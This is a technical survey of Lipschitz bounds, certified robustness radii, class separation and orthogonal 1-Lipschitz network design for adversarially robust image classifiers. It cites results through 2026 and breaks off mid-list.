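Rescaling the scores changes their Lipschitz constant L but not their order, so every label and every true distance to the decision boundary stays the same. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to judge a classifier by the Lipschitz constant of its scores. The ratio of the margin to L does not change under rescaling, so it avoids this problem. However, the network must be trained specifically to make the ratio large, and using the ratio requires an upper bound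 on L, which is usually found by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers.

The predicted label stays the same within a radius of m/(√2 · L) around every input with a margin of at least m. This does not contradict the walk between two labels, because the margin falls to zero somewhere along the walk, outside this set of inputs. Two inputs in the set with different labels must be at least twice the radius apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would have both labels. For m = 3 and L = 1, they are at least 4.24 apart.

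Uniform continuity is enough to guarantee a shared radius of this kind, even without a Lipschitz constant. If the scores are uniformly continuous, then for each m > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that moving any input by less than δ changes every score by less than m/2. At an input with margin m or more, the highest score then falls by less than m/2 and every other score rises by less than m/2, so the predicted label does not change. By the Heine–Cantor theorem, every continuous score function on the cube of images is uniformly continuous, so for each m > 0 it has one positive radius that is valid at all inputs with a margin of at least m. The theorem does not limit how many inputs have smaller margins, and in principle these could include every natural photograph.

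### Are real classes far enough apart?

A classifier can give every natural image the correct label with a common safe radius only if images of different classes keep a minimum distance from each other. Two classes A and B, such as all images of cats and all images of dogs, are a positive distance apart if they are disjoint and compact. The distance dist(x, B) from x to the nearest point of B is a 1-Lipschitz function of x, by the triangle inequality. It is therefore continuous and has a smallest value D on the compact set A, which is the distance between the classes. D cannot be zero, because a point of A at distance zero from the closed set B would also belong to B, and the classes are disjoint.

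The distances also provide a classifier. Define the score

g(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / 2,

and choose A where g is positive and B where it is negative. Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so half their difference is 1-Lipschitz too. On A the score is at least D/2, and on B it is at most −D/2. Every image in either class therefore keeps its correct label under any change smaller than D/2. No correct classifier on the cube can guarantee a larger common radius, since the midpoint between the two closest images of A and B can have only one label.

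Compactness is important here. On the real line, let A be the set of whole numbers n ≥ 2, and let B be the set of numbers n + 1/n for the same n. The sets are closed and disjoint, but the distance between n and n + 1/n shrinks to zero as n grows. The continuous score (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)) equals 1 on all of A and −1 on all of B. No uniformly continuous score can do this, because it would have to change by 2 over arbitrarily short distances. With the continuous score, each input in A and B has a safe radius, but no single radius works for all of them.

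In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved a version of the two-class result and extended it to any number of classes. They also measured the separation in four image collections by finding, for every training image, the nearest training image from another class. They measured distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The table lists the smallest distance in each collection and compares half of it with the usual attack size at the time.

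| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In all four collections, a classifier could in principle label every training image correctly and withstand the usual attacks. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger than those between training images of different classes. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. With those images included, the smallest distance was zero, so a strict minimum can depend on a single labelling mistake.

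The smallest distance in a sample cannot rise as the sample grows, so these figures are upper limits for the classes as a whole. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, object to assuming a fixed gap because they expect the smallest distance to keep shrinking with more data. If people labeled every image in a gradual transition from cat to dog as one or the other, the walk argument would apply to the true labels as well, and the gap would be zero. A positive gap therefore requires images in between that belong to neither class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not cover the full distribution, but point out that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

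Even a wide gap does not make a robust classifier easy to learn. The score g uses the distance to every possible cat, but training provides only a sample of cats. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods with the best robustness also did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced this difference. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize to new images, and emphasizes the role of the amount of training data.

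A theorem by Leino and colleagues has the same limitation. If bounds on the slope near each point certify a finite set of inputs, then some other classifier certifies all of them with a single global Lipschitz constant. Its score grows with the distance to the boundary between differently labelled points, much like g. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but Leino and colleagues warn that training may not find it.

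### Classes that fill too much of the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) reached a much more pessimistic result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by looking at volume instead of gaps. They assume that the images of class c have a probability density of at most U_c on the cube. A density of 1 everywhere means uniform random noise, and a larger U_c allows the class to concentrate in a smaller part of the cube. The classifier can be any rule that labels every point, as long as it assigns label c to at most half of the cube's volume.

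An image of class c is safe up to distance ε if it has the label c and lies further than ε from every point with another label. Those other points fill at least half of the cube. Isoperimetric inequalities limit how much volume can lie further than ε from such a large set, because they give a minimum for how much a set grows when everything within ε of it is added. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, for the Gaussian distribution, the sets that grow most slowly are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary.

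Shafahi and colleagues carry this over to the cube with a function that turns each Gaussian coordinate into a uniform one and shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π). In Euclidean distance, the safe volume is then at most ½ · exp(−πε²). Since the density is at most U_c,

safe share of class c ≤ ½ · U_c · exp(−πε²).

For U_c = 1, at most 2.2% of images in the class are safe at ε = 1, and fewer than two in a million at ε = 2. The rest are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε. The formula does not include the number of pixels, although the cube's diagonal grows with that number. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, the diagonal is about 55, so a distance of 2 is small by comparison.

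The result depends heavily on U_c. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.99 instead of 1. With 3,072 pixel values, its density is 0.99⁻³⁰⁷², or about 2.6 × 10¹³. The bound on the safe share then stays above 100%, and so excludes nothing, until ε reaches about 3.1. Natural images are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, the density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that an attacker can first add a little random noise, which spreads the images over a positive volume, and then attack the noisy images. Even then, nobody knows the value of U_c for a real class.

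The formula stays the same if distance means the largest change to any pixel value, but it gives a weak limit because only values of ε well below 1 are of interest. At ε = 0.031, it allows almost half of a uniformly spread class to be safe, and it sets no limit for any class with U_c above about 2. Shafahi and colleagues show that their proof is not the cause of this weakness, since some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly as the formula allows.

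Adding pixels does not by itself make the limit worse. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that the unavoidable Euclidean attack size grows by exactly the factor b. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, withstanding changes about twice as large each time the image width doubled. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two kinds of image have almost the same number of pixel values. This is probably because photographs vary more within each class, which means a lower U_c.

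The isoperimetric bound and the separation theorem are compatible. If classes are a Euclidean distance D apart, the score g makes every image safe up to D/2. The bound then implies that U_c ≥ 2 · exp(πD²/4) for any class c that g assigns to at most half of the cube, which is about 570,000 when D = 4. Well-separated classes must therefore be highly concentrated, which is plausible for photographs. The measurements by Yang and colleagues make it likely that a classifier can be both accurate and robust to small changes in each pixel value. The bound by Shafahi and colleagues rules out robustness to larger Euclidean changes when classes are sufficiently spread out, but it does not establish that classes of real photographs are that spread out.

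Isoperimetric arguments can also apply to the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with random weights and no restriction on width, have adversarial examples. A standard design therefore does not guarantee robust labels, even if the data allow them.

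### Average distance to the boundary

Since no positive radius holds everywhere, one alternative is to average the radius over all inputs. Liu and Hansen call this average-like quantity class stability. For a classification function f on a compact domain M, let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. The class stability is the total

S(f) = ∫ h(x) dx over M,

which is the average distance to the decision boundary multiplied by the volume of M. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, it is finite for every classifier on M that uses at least two labels, and it does not depend on the numbers that happen to represent the classes.

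Four classifiers on [−1, 1] show how class stability ranks classifiers, counting only label changes inside the interval. If the label switches once, at 0, then h(x) = |x| and the class stability is 1. Moving the switch to −0.5 raises the class stability to 1.25, because more inputs are far from the boundary. If the switch stays at 0 but the label is flipped at the two isolated points −0.5 and 0.5, the class stability drops to 0.375, although the paper prints 0.5. If rational and irrational numbers receive opposite labels, every input has inputs with the other label arbitrarily close to it, so the class stability is 0.

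Liu and Hansen prove two theorems about how well networks can match an ideal classifier f. The first is that for every ε > 0, some network gives the same label as f on all inputs in a compact domain, except possibly those within ε of f's decision boundary. One hidden layer is enough if it can be arbitrarily wide. If the network can instead be arbitrarily deep, layers of at most d + q + 2 units are enough, where d is the number of input values and q is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,084 units per layer.

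The proof gives the true class of x the score h(x) and every other class the score 0. These ideal scores are 1-Lipschitz and therefore continuous, so standard approximation theorems supply a network whose scores are everywhere within ε/2 of them. Wherever h(x) > ε, the network scores the true class above ε/2 and every other class below ε/2, so its label is correct. Since h is 1-Lipschitz, an input at distance s from the ideal boundary keeps its correct label under every change smaller than s − ε, so its radius is at most ε smaller than the ideal one.

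The second theorem covers any measurable f on a compact domain, including functions with scattered exceptions. For any two tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, there is a network with one hidden layer that has three properties at once:

- Its class stability is at least that of f minus ε₁.
- It disagrees with f only on a set of volume less than ε₂.
- It agrees with f at any finite list of inputs chosen in advance, provided that each has a positive distance to the boundary.

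This theorem uses a modified distance, which ignores differently labelled points unless they have positive volume. The isolated wrong labels at −0.5 and 0.5 therefore no longer count, and the class stability of that function returns to 1. Even the function that separates rational from irrational numbers has class stability 1, since the rational numbers have zero volume. This makes the theorem very general, but f may have adversarial examples that its class stability does not reflect.

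So stable networks do exist for classification on compact domains, which answers the question in the paper's title, but they can be hard to find. Liu and Hansen point out that for some problems a suitable network provably exists, but no algorithm can compute it beyond a certain accuracy. Ordinary training also optimizes for something other than the ideal scores in the proof and usually does not produce them. A network whose scores are within ε/2 of the ideal ones can still have many small, steep ripples in its scores. Its labels would then be stable, but its Lipschitz constant would be so large that the margin certificate could prove very little of this stability.

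Compactness is again essential. One network may not suffice on an unbounded domain, so Liu and Hansen suggest choosing a compact region around each input and a network for that region. The network's size might then have to change with the input, and they leave open whether an algorithm can make this choice.

A high class stability also permits weak spots, since inputs far from the boundary can make up for inputs right beside it. On the cube of images, the integral gives equal weight to equal volumes, and most of the volume consists of images that look like noise. von Berg and colleagues therefore average the distance over the data distribution instead, and study how large a model must be to achieve a high value. They assume that the data satisfy an isoperimetric condition, as evenly distributed points on a sphere do, and that no classifier in the family is perfect, for instance because some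 labels are wrong. A classifier that nevertheless fits its n training examples better than the best possible error rate on new data then has, with high probability, an average distance to the boundary of at most about a constant times

√(p / (n · d)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and p measures the size of the family, roughly its number of parameters. With as many parameters as examples, the limit is proportional to 1/√d, which is small for images. Keeping it from shrinking as d grows takes on the order of n · d parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is about 150 million, or fewer if the images vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks did have a larger average distance to the boundary, and that it rose together with test accuracy.

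## How large is the guaranteed radius for an ordinary network?

The radius given by the margin certificate is the margin divided by the product of √2 and an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The upper bound is usually found by multiplying together a Lipschitz constant for each layer. For a network trained without attention to its Lipschitz constant, this bound is often so large that the radius is smaller than the smallest change an image file can record.

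### From layer norms to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. A convolutional layer corresponds to an enormous matrix, but it acts on each spatial frequency separately. Szegedy and colleagues therefore took the Fourier transform of the filters, which gives one small matrix per frequency, and used the largest norm among these matrices. Their results for AlexNet, with the product up to each layer, are:

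| Layer | Bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

ReLU units and max pooling contribute a factor of at most 1. AlexNet also has contrast normalization, which contributes a factor of ε^(−γ), where ε and γ are constants of the layer. If ε is at least 1, this factor is at most 1 and the bound for the whole network is 792,792.

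With a margin of 10, the guaranteed Euclidean radius is 10/(1.414 × 792,792), or about 0.0000089. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is about 440 times the radius. No other 8-bit image lies within the radius, so the certificate covers no 8-bit image except the original.

The margin would have to be about 4,400 to cover a change of one grey level in a single pixel value, and about 1.7 million to cover a one-level change in every value of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

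The true safe distance may be far larger than the guaranteed 0.0000089. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, which for an image of this size is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5. That is roughly 280,000 times the guaranteed radius, and neither result shows where between the two distances the label first changes.

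### Why the product is too large

Suppose a network has two inputs and two layers. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. After a ReLU, the second layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 100. But the scalings cancel, so the network just applies ReLU to each coordinate, which has Lipschitz constant 1. With a margin of 3, the product bound gives a radius of 0.0212, while the exact constant gives 2.12.

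The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues describe a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman of how well two random directions align in high dimensions. ReLU units can improve the alignment by switching off every coordinate where the two directions have opposite signs. Even then, the overlap tends to 1/π, or about 0.32, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

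If this held at all seven junctions between AlexNet's eight layers, and each layer stretched only one direction strongly, the bound would fall by a factor of π⁷, or about 3,000. The constant would be about 262, and a margin of 10 would give a radius of 0.027, or almost seven grey levels in one pixel value. But the directions in trained networks are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate of how loose the bound is and does not certify the radius.

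ReLU units can also make the product too large when there is only one input direction. The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden units. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The exact constant is 1, because at most one unit is active at a time.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is affine on each region of inputs where the same units are active. Its Lipschitz constant over the whole space is the largest spectral norm among these affine pieces, and *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the exact constant this way. The number of pieces makes this difficult, since 100 hidden units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns of active units.

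Computing the Lipschitz constant is hard even for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose the score is the sum of aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x) over the hidden units. The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢ for the active units. If the vectors wᵢ are linearly independent, every pattern of active units occurs somewhere, so the Lipschitz constant is the greatest length that the sum of a subset of the vectors aᵢwᵢ can have. Finding the best subset is at least as hard as maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

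Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues also cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that rules out efficient approximation, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard logic problems are. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods based on integer programming or branch and bound, all of which take exponential time in the worst case.

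### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Semidefinite programming gives a bound between the product and the exact constant. It uses the fact that when the input to a ReLU unit changes by d, its output changes by some p between 0 and d, so p(d − p) ≥ 0. For |x|, let p and q be the output changes of the two units. The input to the second unit changes by −d, so q(−d − q) ≥ 0 as well. Expanding the brackets confirms that

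d² − (p + q)² = (d − p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q).

Every term on the right is at least zero, so the network's output change p + q is never larger than d in absolute value. This proves the exact constant of 1 without checking any activation patterns. For larger networks, the method LipSDP uses a solver to search for weights on these inequalities that prove the smallest possible bound.

The solver's matrix condition grows with the network's depth, so LipSDP needs a lot of time and memory for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews faster versions. ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while ECLipsE-Fast needs less computation but usually gives looser bounds.

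Another way to reduce the bound is to consider only inputs near one image. Some ReLU units are then always active and others never are, so only the rest can change the slope. Fast-Lip, described by Luo and colleagues, sorts the units into these three groups and bounds each entry of the gradient. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) applies the same idea to semidefinite bounds by using the narrower range of slopes that each unit can have near the image. A local constant is valid only inside the ball for which it was computed, so the certified radius cannot exceed that ball's radius. If the margin is 3 and the constant is 10 within a distance of 0.1, the formula gives 0.212, but the certified radius is only 0.1.

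Exact local constants are also intractable to compute in general. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), methods that combine gradient bounds with branch and bound are nearly as tight as exact integer programming and can handle somewhat larger networks. Local constants must be computed separately for each image, whereas a global constant covers all of them.

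Rounding errors can invalidate a bound even if the theory behind it is correct. Zhou and colleagues avoid this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower limit that is always rounded down and an upper limit that is always rounded up. Their method encloses all gradients on a box of inputs, then divides the box into smaller ones to tighten the bounds. They prove that it can reach any desired accuracy for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position, a condition that excludes certain coincidences in the weights. The method does not scale to large networks, but it is useful for checking faster methods, and it revealed errors in an exact method that used ordinary floating-point numbers.

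Sampling takes much less computation, but its errors can be unsafe. CLEVER computes gradients at random points near an image and fits a probability distribution to the largest ones. It uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. If the samples miss a small steep region, the estimate is too low and the radius too large. Zhou and colleagues note that CLEVER can be inaccurate even on small networks. They consider underestimates more serious than overestimates, since an overestimate only makes a certificate weaker.

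Even the product of layer norms can be underestimated, which inflates the certified radius. Programs often estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the norm from below, so it is too low if the iteration stops early. Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above. Brau and colleagues also describe a model produced by exploiting flaws in published certification software. The software certified the model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than a valid certificate would allow.

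### Measuring the modulus from data

In May 2026, Dölz, Multerer and Palma proposed in *Beyond Lipschitz* to assess networks by their discrete modulus of continuity, the largest difference in output between any two data points at most t apart. Computing it requires only inputs and outputs, so it works for any architecture.

The result is a curve, which can give more information than a single constant. For example, tanh(x) on [−100, 100] has Lipschitz constant 1, so the constant alone bounds the difference between the outputs at the two ends by 200, but they differ by less than 2. The modulus of continuity levels off just below 2. The slope of the lowest straight line through the origin that stays above the curve also gives an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. This estimate equals the steepest slope between any two data points, so it tends to be too low, whereas the layer product tends to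 be too high.

The discrete modulus guarantees nothing between the data points. For example, sin²(100πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.01. If the data consist of those points, the discrete modulus is zero at all distances, yet the function rises from 0 to 1 halfway between neighbouring points. Dölz and colleagues prove that if every point of the domain is within r/2 of a data point, then for t ≥ r,

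0 ≤ ω(t) − ω_N(t) ≤ 3ω(r),

where ω is the true modulus and ω_N the discrete one. Using this as a guarantee requires densely spaced data and a separate bound on ω(r), which is itself part of the unknown modulus.

Image collections are far too sparse for the theorem to be useful. The 784-pixel MNIST images lie in a cube where a typical image of random noise is about 16 away from every digit, so r would have to be at least 32. No two points in the cube are more than 28 apart, so the theorem does not cover any distance that occurs there.

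The experiments show what the discrete modulus can do as a diagnostic. On the California housing data, where a model predicts house prices from a few measurements, a network with one affine layer had an exact Lipschitz constant of 1.12, and the data gave 1.11. Over 100 random initializations, the estimate was never off by more than about 0.011. For deeper ReLU networks on the same data, Dölz and colleagues compared three figures:

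| Layers × units per layer | Layer product | ECLipsE | Estimate from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 × 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 × 100 | 9,090 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| 20 × 50 | 1.04 × 10¹² | 0.057 | 0.00000013 |

The 20-layer network's layer product exceeded a trillion, even though the network had learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same prediction for every house. A function can therefore have a huge layer product and still barely change across the data. In the first two rows, the estimate from data is higher than the ECLipsE figure. Actual pairs of points reach that slope, so those ECLipsE figures cannot be valid upper bounds. Dölz and colleagues report such underestimates for four of their nine networks.

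They also compared the networks' curves with the correct labels' curve, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. On MNIST, three-layer networks scored about 0.01 before training and 0.95 after. But 20-layer networks designed to underfit scored between 0.54 and 0.86, so a fairly high score does not by itself show that a network has learned the task well.

For large collections, Dölz and colleagues compare only pairs within small batches, which can miss steep pairs. On MNIST, the estimated constant rose from 0.179 with batches of 10 images to 0.242 when they compared all pairs of the 70,000 images. For AlexNet on ImageNet, batches of 1,000 images gave an estimate of 0.0106, and the computation took more than seven hours.

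The AlexNet figure cannot be close to the network's true constant. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a constant of 0.0106, a change of length 2.5 would alter the scores by less than 0.03. That could flip only labels with tiny margins, but Szegedy and colleagues changed the label of every image they tried on their own AlexNet. Comparing different photographs, which are far apart, mostly measures gradual differences and misses steep changes close to each image. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same pattern in a convolutional network. The largest local constant was about a thousand times the constant measured empirically, and the slope was this steep only in a small neighbourhood of each sample.

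### Loose bounds and real fragility

A small certified radius may be due to a loose bound or a steep network. An attack can help distinguish these cases because it gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a change of length s to the input reduces a margin of m to zero, the constant is at least m/(√2 · s).

In an example from Brau and colleagues, a ResNet-56, which is a 56-layer image network, has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at least about 103. Even a better method of computing the constant could not certify a radius above 0.07 for this image, because the label changes there. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

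A Euclidean distance of 0.07 corresponds to changing about 320 of the photograph's 3,072 pixel values by one grey level each, or all of them by about a third of a grey level.

### Why random noise misses the boundary

Networks can withstand much larger random changes than this. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains why using a flat decision boundary at distance ε from an image. Moving the image straight towards the boundary changes the label after distance ε. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to that path, so most of the change runs parallel to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise of length 10ε typically moves the image only about 0.18ε towards or away from the boundary.

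For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ ≥ ε in n dimensions, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this is about one in ten million. Testing a few thousand noisy copies of such an image would almost certainly miss the nearby boundary.

Sutton and colleagues compared random changes with adversarial attacks on networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Median test accuracy was 95.8%, and an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these vulnerable images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to a fixed multiple of the successful attack's size. At least one random change caused an error for 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the attack's size, 2.57% when it was five times, and 40.57% when it was ten times. On ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values, random changes up to ten times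 the attack's size caused errors for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images with a ResNet50 and 1.4% with a VGG19.

On CIFAR-10, the flat-boundary formula predicts that 2,000 random changes, each ten times the attack's size, will cause an error on at most about 0.02% of images, but the observed rate was 40%. Real boundaries curve, and the attack may not have found the nearest point on them. The formula explains why random changes are much less effective than deliberate ones, but it does not give accurate error rates for these networks.

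In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding even large random noise during training did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attacks, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

Random changes become more dangerous when the data vary in only a few directions. In five dimensions, noise from a ball of radius 10ε crosses a flat boundary about 41% of the time. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) found that random, meaning-preserving changes to prompts substantially reduced language models' performance. This result seemed to contradict Sutton and colleagues, but further analysis showed that the models' internal features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions.

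More pixels may also make deliberate attacks easier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become consistently easier to create as resolution increases, even though real image classes are too concentrated for the general impossibility theorems to apply. Forcing a particular wrong label takes little more distortion than causing any error. In the worst case for one image collection, this extra distortion, measured as mean squared change, fell from 0.0035 at a resolution of 64 to 0.000093 at 400.

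However, this measure averages over pixels, and an image 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many pixels as one 64 pixels wide. The average fell by a factor of about 38, so the total squared change stayed nearly the same. The experiments do not establish whether the growing vulnerability comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

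## Can a network be built so that the bound is useful?

In an ordinary network, the product of the layer norms is much larger than the Lipschitz constant, because successive layers stretch different directions. Layers that preserve the length of every vector avoid this problem. The product of their norms is 1, so a margin of 0.2 certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. That is roughly 16,000 times the radius that AlexNet's layer norms gave for a margin of 10.

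### Weight matrices that preserve length

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix preserves all distances, since

‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

Luo and colleagues also cover rectangular matrices. A matrix W with fewer outputs than inputs maps some directions to zero, but if WWᵀ = I, its Lipschitz constant is still 1.

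An ordinary training step adds an arbitrary matrix to W, so W does not stay orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by whether they change the loss, the formula for the weights or the optimizer.

An orthogonality penalty adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero only when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value s of W with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few such steps per training update, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. The errors compound across layers, so if 32 layers each have norm 1.01, the product of their norms is 1.37.

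A parameterization lets the optimizer change a matrix θ freely and computes the weights from it by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ). The matrix A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and its exponential is the series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing every term gives exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A), so WᵀW = exp(−A) · exp(A) = I.

Suppose θ has rows (2, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and A² = −0.25 · I. The even terms of the series add up to cos(0.5) · I, and the odd terms add up to a matrix with rows (0, sin(0.5)) and (−sin(0.5), 0). W therefore has rows (0.878, 0.479) and (−0.479, 0.878), which is a rotation by 0.5 radians. It turns the vector (3, 4) into (4.55, 2.07), and both have length 5. W is still a rotation whatever the optimizer does to θ.

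Stopping the series early breaks the guarantee. In this example, I + A + A²/2 stretches every vector by 0.8%, and 32 such layers together could have a Lipschitz constant of 1.28. For a rotation by an angle t, the truncated series stretches vectors by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4), so the error is tiny when t is small.

An optimizer that stays on the set of orthogonal matrices takes advantage of this. It starts from an orthogonal W, computes the gradient G of the loss, and updates the weights by

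W_new = W · exp(−α(WᵀG − GᵀW)/2),

where α is the step size. The exponent has the same property as A, so the new matrix is a product of two orthogonal matrices and is itself orthogonal. Since each step is small, a few terms of the series are enough. A parameterization has to handle the whole of θ − θᵀ, which may be large, and it repeats the calculation in every layer throughout training.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because the condition involves one small matrix for each spatial frequency. Some methods make each of these matrices orthogonal, but then every layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training. The software library *Orthogonium* (2025) builds orthogonal convolutions directly on the pixel grid, with a reported slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet.

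### Training for larger margins

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have tiny margins, for example if it gives almost the same scores to every image. Its certificates would then be valid but close to zero. A suitable loss function makes training enlarge the margins. One common choice is

loss = cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − ξe_y)/τ), y),

where e_y is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. The offset ξ lowers the correct class's score during training, so the network has to win by more than ξ. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss falls as the lead grows.

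With two classes and a lead of 0.2 for the correct one, the loss is log(1 + exp(−(0.2 − ξ)/τ)). At τ = 0.05 and ξ = 0 this is only 0.02, so enlarging the lead would reduce the loss very little. Setting ξ = 0.2 raises the loss to 0.69, and it doesn't fall back to 0.02 until the lead reaches 0.4. The offset of 0.2 equals the lead that a 1-Lipschitz network needs to certify a radius of 36/255, a standard radius in tests on images.

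Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect on the loss as raising the permitted Lipschitz constant to 1/τ. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained versions of the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits L. They certified each network at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.14, and attacked it at the larger radius of 0.5:

| Limit L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
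|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Rescaling the scores of a trained network leaves its radius unchanged, but changing L before training matters because the loss depends on the size of the scores. At L = 128, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 26, and cross-entropy is already close to zero at much smaller margins. At L = 1, the scores differ so little that the network underfits, which reduces both its accuracy and the number of images it can certify. The last row also shows how loose a certificate can be. The network with L = 128 still labelled a third of the images correctly under attack at radius 0.5, although hardly any had a certificate at 0.14.

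Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. The offset ξ separately controls the trade-off between certified and clean accuracy. With L set this way, raising ξ from 0 to 3 increased certified accuracy from 34.5% to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones gained little. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Their network uses neither convolutions nor attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. An image passes through it as a grid of positions, each holding a vector of numbers called channels, and each block has three steps:

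1. Add a learned number to every position, so that later steps can tell positions apart. This doesn't affect distances between inputs.
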